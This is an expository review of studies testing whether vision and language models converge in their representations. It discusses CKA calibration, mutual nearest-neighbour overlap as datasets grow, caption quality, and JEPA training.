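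Even those remaining links may be short. Suppose 1,000 inputs form ten tight groups of 100, with the groups far apart. The tree has 99 links inside each group and nine between groups. Two networks with the same links inside groups could arrange the groups in completely different ways and still share 990 of 999 links. You and colleagues concede that individual links need not be long and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry. Their metric is global in that the tree must connect every input, but the score gives very little weight to how distant parts of the dataset are arranged.

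### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the retest by Gröger and colleagues. Because CKA's chance baseline depends on effective dimension, the threshold for the maximum score across layer pairs tends to be set by the pair with the highest baseline, even if the highest real score comes from another pair.

In this invented example, the vision model stays the same and the threshold equals the baseline:

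| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA over layer pairs | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance baseline of that layer pair | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest baseline of any layer pair | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated score of the best layer pair alone | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The best-matching layers are more similar in the larger model, and chance adds no more to their score than it does in the smaller model. But the larger model also has a layer with a high effective dimension, which raises the threshold and lowers the calibrated maximum. Mutual kNN does not have this problem because its baseline is the same for every pair of layers.

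Something similar happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of each model on its own, so it is little evidence of how well vision and language models agree.

This objection does not undermine Gröger and colleagues' false-positive guarantee. A calibrated maximum above zero is still good evidence that some pair of layers is related, but its size is not a valid basis for comparing models whose layers have different baselines.

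If the layers are chosen in advance, one layer can't set the threshold for another. When Shi and colleagues used the middle layers or the last layers, with the same preprocessing as Huh and colleagues, the trend of calibrated CKA with language model size kept its sign. This is only moderately strong evidence against the claim that the trend disappears, because a trend can keep its sign and still shrink, and the middle or last layers may not be the ones that match best. Shi and colleagues also prove that calibration can reverse a trend at fixed layers if the baseline grows fast enough.

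Debiased CKA offers another way to check, because its baseline is zero for every pair of layers. In the retest, its correlation with language ability was 0.65 before calibration and −0.01 after. The drop is puzzling because, according to a formula in *From Plato to Aristotle*, chance scores of debiased CKA on 1,024 inputs typically differ from zero by only about 0.0014. Even the highest of several thousand chance scores should be small, so subtracting it should hardly affect the trend. Either the models' debiased scores differed by little more than these fluctuations, and the 0.65 describes a tiny rise, or something else in the procedure changed the models' order. The size of the uncalibrated scores would show which explanation is right.

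### Agreement on the order of distances

Two networks can agree on the order of all distances between inputs, from the closest pair to the farthest, but disagree on the distances themselves. This case falls between agreeing only on neighbours and agreeing on distances, and the debate about those two leaves it out. The networks would have identical neighbours and spanning trees, but their CKA could be low. Shi and colleagues use cases like this to argue that the studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength.

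They prove that different training objectives can produce this pattern. Their theorem concerns an idealised version of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell inputs that belong together from random pairs. With enough data, a learner with one common objective recovers the true squared distance D between inputs, while a learner with another objective arrives at

$$g(D)=2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

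where t is a constant of the model called the temperature. At t = 0.1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 become 0.79, 1.84 and 2.00. The order is intact, but the second learner places a moderately distant input almost as far away as a very distant one. More data doesn't bring the two closer, and their CKA stays below 1.

Vision and language models have different objectives, which could explain why they share neighbours without sharing distances. This is only a possible explanation, because the theorem assumes a small, finite world and some results on trained networks contradicted the theory's predictions. RSA with Spearman correlation would be a more direct test, since it compares the order of all distances and has a chance baseline near zero. If the RSA score rose with the models' ability, the networks would be converging on far more than local neighbourhoods, even if CKA stayed flat.

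### Global convergence remains an open question

The evidence so far neither establishes nor rules out global convergence. Raw CKA rises with language ability, but so does the effect of chance on the score. The trend is weaker after calibration, but the calibration method can itself weaken or reverse a real trend. Spanning trees don't settle the question either, because most of their shared links join nearest neighbours.

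The results at fixed layers and the uncalibrated trend in debiased CKA give some reason to think that overall geometry becomes more similar. But even a well-established rise in CKA would need further checks, because better language models might just separate obvious kinds of Wikipedia image, such as portraits and maps, more strongly. That could raise CKA without any closer agreement within each kind.

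A better test would choose the matching layers on one set of image-caption pairs and compute debiased CKA on another, with many more pairs than the networks have effective dimensions. It would also need more language models per family, since LLaMA-1 has only four sizes. To show whether any remaining rise reflects more than the broadest distinctions, it would recompute the scores after removing the largest component from each network, and separately for each kind of image.

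## Whether vision and language models agree on which inputs are neighbours

Mutual kNN scores still rose with model ability after Gröger and colleagues calibrated them, so much of the case for convergence between vision and language models now depends on shared neighbours. But a neighbour is only the closest item available, which may not be very close in a test set of 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions.

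### Neighbours in a small test set

Suppose one item is a photograph of a puffin on a cliff, with the caption "Puffin on Skomer Island, Wales", and the only other seabird among the 1,000 items is a gull. The gull is the puffin's nearest neighbour in both models, in the vision model because of its shape and in the language model because its caption also names a seabird.

Suppose a small dataset includes a captioned photo of a puffin on Skomer, and the only other seabird is a gull. A vision model and a language model might both pick the gull as the puffin's nearest neighbour, but that agreement would show only that both can tell seabirds from everything else. A dataset of a million items might include hundreds of puffins and dozens of views of Skomer. The vision model's nearest image could then be a puffin in the same pose in Iceland, while the language model's nearest caption could be for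 a picture of Skomer's harbour. The models would now disagree, even though neither had changed.

Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested the effect of pool size by keeping the number of query items at about 1,000 and enlarging the pool that could supply their neighbours. When the pool grew from 1,024 to a million items from WIT, a collection of Wikipedia images and captions, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA. Many neighbours in the small pool had therefore been poor matches.

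Agreement between the two models fell as better matches became available. With k = 10, mutual kNN dropped from 0.135 on the 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million items from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. This means an image and its caption shared 1.35 of their ten neighbours on average in the smaller set and 0.08 in the larger one. With k = 1, the score dropped from 0.058 to 0.001. The switch from Wikipedia to web images could explain some of this, but scores also fell steadily within WIT.

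Even 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance score for a set of that size, compared with 14 times for 0.135 in the small set, so the models are still related. However, most of the single nearest neighbours they still shared in the large sets were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed, such as a picture cropped a few pixels differently, and models need little shared understanding to recognise those.

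### Controls for the metric, the layers and the captions

Mutual kNN could fall in large sets for any two models, because there are more candidates for each nearest neighbour. Koepke and colleagues checked this with pairs of models of the same modality. With k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every set size up to a million, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores for same-modality pairs at most halved as the sets grew, while the score between vision and language fell by a factor of about 50 over the same range.

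Agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently, was also much more stable than agreement in the cross-modal pairs, so the stability was not limited to models from one family. The fall in cross-modal agreement persisted when the researchers reselected the best layers at each set size and when they used larger models or other families. It also appeared between text and video and between text and audio, on sets of up to 100,000 items.

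Two vision models receive the same photograph, whereas a language model receives only its caption. To test whether detail missing from the captions explained why scores fell as the set grew, the researchers had Gemini write descriptions of about 500 words for each of the million WIT images. Scores were higher with these descriptions but still fell as the set grew.

The score was stable when k was always one percent of the set's size, which is 10 for 1,024 items, 10,000 for a million and 150,000 for 15 million. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues called local also covered about one percent of their data, which would be 10,000 items in a set of a million.

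The tendency of stronger language models to agree better with vision models depended on k in the same way. It was clear on 1,024 items with k = 10, disappeared on a million items with k = 10, and returned on the million items with k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories, which they would expect from overlapping internet data, and that the tendency holds only at this coarse level.

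### One image with many captions

The standard test pairs each image with one caption, although many captions can fit the same image and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this one-to-one pairing with a collection that has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each photograph. Mutual kNN with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per photograph.

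These drops shouldn't count as further evidence that the models disagree. If a prompt has 12 images, the ten nearest neighbours of one image may all be other images for that prompt. The language model has only one representation of the prompt, so its ten neighbours must be other prompts. The overlap is then zero even if the two models arrange the prompts identically. On the same data, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 as captions were added. The researchers accept that the drops are a limitation of the test.

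### Is the shared structure only coarse?

Koepke and colleagues also looked for the shared structure directly, using ImageNet photographs with long descriptions written by Gemini. They used RSA with Spearman correlation to compare the order of all pairwise distances in the vision and language models, and varied how many of the largest principal components they kept from each. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. In the same test, agreement fell by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models. Adding the smaller components kept bringing each model closer to its own full ordering, so they held structure rather than noise, but each model represents that structure in its own way.

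CKA fell by only 0.01 despite this disagreement. The three largest components accounted for about 30 percent of the variance in each model but 80 percent of the weight in CKA. CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of its level between vision models. For RSA, the figure was only 51 to 58 percent.

Another result from the same experiments fits the coarse reading less well. Within single ImageNet classes, cross-modal RSA reached 77 to 85 percent of the level between vision models. For the class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84 percent of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement between vision models, then, vision and language models agree about as well on differences within a class as on how the classes are arranged. They therefore seem to share more than the categories, perhaps including an animal's surroundings or the number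 of objects in view. But the ImageNet set has only 50 photographs per class, so this doesn't show that the models would agree on a photograph's nearest neighbour among several thousand puffins.

### Why a larger set is a harder test

Shi and colleagues argue that agreement falls as the set grows at least partly because what the test measures changes. Suppose a boundary around each item encloses its k nearest neighbours in the first model. They prove that the expected number of neighbours on which the two models differ is close to the expected number of items that the second model moves across this boundary. Adding items while keeping k fixed shrinks the boundary, so the test compares the models over shorter distances.

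A rough calculation shows how much the size of the dataset can affect neighbour agreement. If the data spread evenly over ten dimensions, the number of items within a distance r of a given item is proportional to r¹⁰, so in a set a thousand times larger, the tenth-nearest neighbour is about half as far away. Suppose the second model's distances can differ from the first's by up to 10 percent of the tenth neighbour's distance in the small set. In that set, about 16 items lie beyond the tenth neighbour but within this margin. In the large set, the same error is 20 percent of the tenth neighbour's distance, and about 52 items lie within the margin. More items can therefore displace the ten nearest neighbours, although the models' disagreement about distances hasn't grown.

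Overlap can fall as the set of inputs grows even if the models don't change, but the fall still shows that they disagree over short distances. Models that agreed there would continue to share neighbours. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as the set grows, overlap at fixed k tends to one if the models agree up to a local change of scale, to zero if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, and to a value in between for other smooth relations between the models.

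Captions make the second case likely. "A puffin on a cliff" could describe thousands of photographs that a vision model represents differently, but a language model must give identical captions the same representation.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with short captions written by people. With k = 10, the median overlap of 15 vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. For each kind of pair, they summarised the fall as a slope on logarithmic scales, which can be converted into the loss each time the set doubles.

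| Models compared | Slope | Overlap lost per doubling of the set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models differing only in seed (Pythia-410M) | −0.01 | under 1 |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 14 |
| Vision and language model | −0.57 | 33 |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | 50 |

As the set grows, vision-language pairs lose overlap much faster than same-modality pairs but more slowly than chance, so both the scale effect and the disagreement are real. When k was the same fraction of the set, median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4 percent, which matches the stability Koepke and colleagues reported. Shi and colleagues present these numbers mainly as measurements. They had planned to test directly whether their law could predict overlap on new data, but none of their methods for estimating the quantities it required passed a preliminary check.

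### Does the trend continue in newer language models?

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 items with 55 language models, of which Huh and colleagues had used 19 and the other 36 were newer. They fitted a line to the older models that predicted mutual kNN with DINOv2 from a benchmark score, then checked how well it predicted the newer ones.

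The line had some success on two measures close to what language models are trained to do, with an R² of 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text and 0.30 for choosing a plausible continuation of a story. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. A negative value means the line predicted the newer models worse than their own average would have. Many of the newer models did better on these tests than the best older model but were no more aligned with DINOv2.

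A negative R² rules out the old line, but alignment could still be rising. If it rose at half the old rate, for example, the line could overshoot enough to make R² negative. On arithmetic problems, the line was already a poor fit for the older models, explaining only 34 percent of the variation among them.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues propose in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that poor captions hide the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on three collections of captioned images. WIT has short, noisy captions, CC3M has web images that were given short machine-written captions for this study, and DOCCI has long, detailed descriptions written by people. For each collection, they correlated mutual kNN with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The intervals in the table are approximate and treat the 21 models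 as independent.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| WIT | 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.74 |
| CC3M | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |

The result for the shortened DOCCI captions suggests that length alone isn't the reason. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative. After calibration, the correlation for full DOCCI captions was 0.66. Accuracy on science questions correlated with alignment even more strongly, at 0.73, but accuracy on arithmetic problems didn't correlate significantly. This makes sense if the agreement comes from knowledge about the visible world, which arithmetic hardly requires.

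The evidence that better captions strengthen the trend is suggestive at most. The intervals overlap widely, and the collections differ in their images as well as their captions. Rewriting the WIT captions and repeating the correlation on the same images would separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

The studies also test newer models differently. The 21 models include old ones, such as BLOOMZ and the first LLaMA, so a gap between old and new models could produce a strong correlation even if alignment has stopped rising among the newest. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend among older models extends to newer ones, but only with poor captions, and nobody has yet reported that test on DOCCI. Herbst and colleagues also used sets of at most 1,024 items, so a trend on DOCCI would not show that newer models agree on finer distinctions.

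### How much agreement is 0.14?

To help judge whether a score such as Huh and colleagues' 0.16 is high, Herbst and colleagues also applied the same metric, with k = 10 and 1,024 items, to models that should agree more. CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding all learned from images paired with text, so each score measures agreement between a model's own image and text representations.

| Models compared | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
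|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models trained separately | 0.143 (DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B) | above 0.3 (best pairs) | above 0.3 (best pairs) |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

Agreement between vision and language models is modest compared with agreement between models of the same modality. A pair of vision models scored 0.538 on WIT, nearly four times the score for the vision model DINOv3 paired with the language model Qwen3-8B. Pairs of language models scored around 0.5.

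The comparison with CLIP looks more favourable. On COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of vision and language models scored higher than CLIP, although the models in each pair were trained separately. Part of CLIP's disadvantage on DOCCI could come from its 77-token limit, which forced the researchers to split long captions and average the results. But the ranking was much the same with shortened captions.

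Scoring higher than CLIP on mutual kNN is less impressive than it sounds, because CLIP isn't directly trained to score well on it. CLIP is trained to place an image near its own caption, while mutual kNN compares distances between images with distances between captions. SigLIP 2 is also trained to match images with text, yet it scores only 0.079 on WIT, about half the score for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B.

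Herbst and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the agreement needs by reducing the language models' representations, which have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, to their largest principal components. Keeping about 100 components preserved most of the overlap with DINOv2, while keeping far fewer destroyed it. Shared neighbours therefore depend on more than the three components at which RSA peaked in the experiments of Koepke and colleagues. Vision and language need not share 100 directions, however, because a language model's 100 largest components may preserve most of its own neighbours, including those that are not neighbours in the vision model.

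### Raising overlap without a larger model

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that the training method can affect overlap more than language ability does. This makes the rise in overlap with language ability weaker evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar representations to two views of the same thing. The paper's text model is trained on pairs of descriptions of the same scene, so it learns to ignore differences in wording.

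A JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany 940 million web images, scored 0.184 for agreement with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 items. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. CLIP's text encoder scored 0.124. Its score in the previous table was higher, at 0.199, because that table compared it with CLIP's own image encoder. On the same texts, next-word training needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111, while the JEPA reached 0.109 with 21.6 million.

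The small model agrees better with DINOv2 than Qwen2.5-72B does, although it isn't a more capable language model generally, because its training rewards representing the scene and discarding the phrasing. That training also uses information from outside the text about which texts describe the same scene, and ordinary language models aren't trained with this information.

Balestriero and LeCun support their method with a proof that JEPAs for different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world and the best solution is unique up to rotation. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, so the proof doesn't show that scaling them will bring about convergence. The score of 0.184 is still far below the level between two vision models.

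### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that vision and language models share many more neighbours than expected by chance. They also accept that in large sets this agreement persists when k, the number of neighbours compared, grows with the set, and weakens when k stays fixed. Shi and colleagues interpret the weakening as the result of testing at a finer scale, but they don't claim that the models pass the finer test.

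The remaining dispute is mostly about which level of agreement to call convergence. Koepke and colleagues reserve the word for representations that also match in fine detail. That is a fair reading of the Platonic hypothesis, whose idealised learners agree on all distances. You and colleagues apply the word to growing agreement about which inputs are related, even if their distances differ. By that definition, a rise in mutual kNN over 1,024 items counts as convergence. A pair of models can show this looser agreement without matching in fine detail, because items can share a neighbourhood of 10,000 without sharing their ten nearest neighbours.

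Two of the disagreements are factual: whether agreement is still rising among the newest language models when the captions are good, and how much fine agreement captions allow at all. Koepke and colleagues compare cross-modal scores with scores from models that receive identical inputs, which is a demanding ceiling. A fairer ceiling would come from giving a single language model two captions of each image, written by different people, and measuring how many neighbours the two sets of representations share among a million items. If that score also collapsed, much of the missing agreement would come from the captions. If it stayed high, the difference would lie in how vision and language models organise their inputs.
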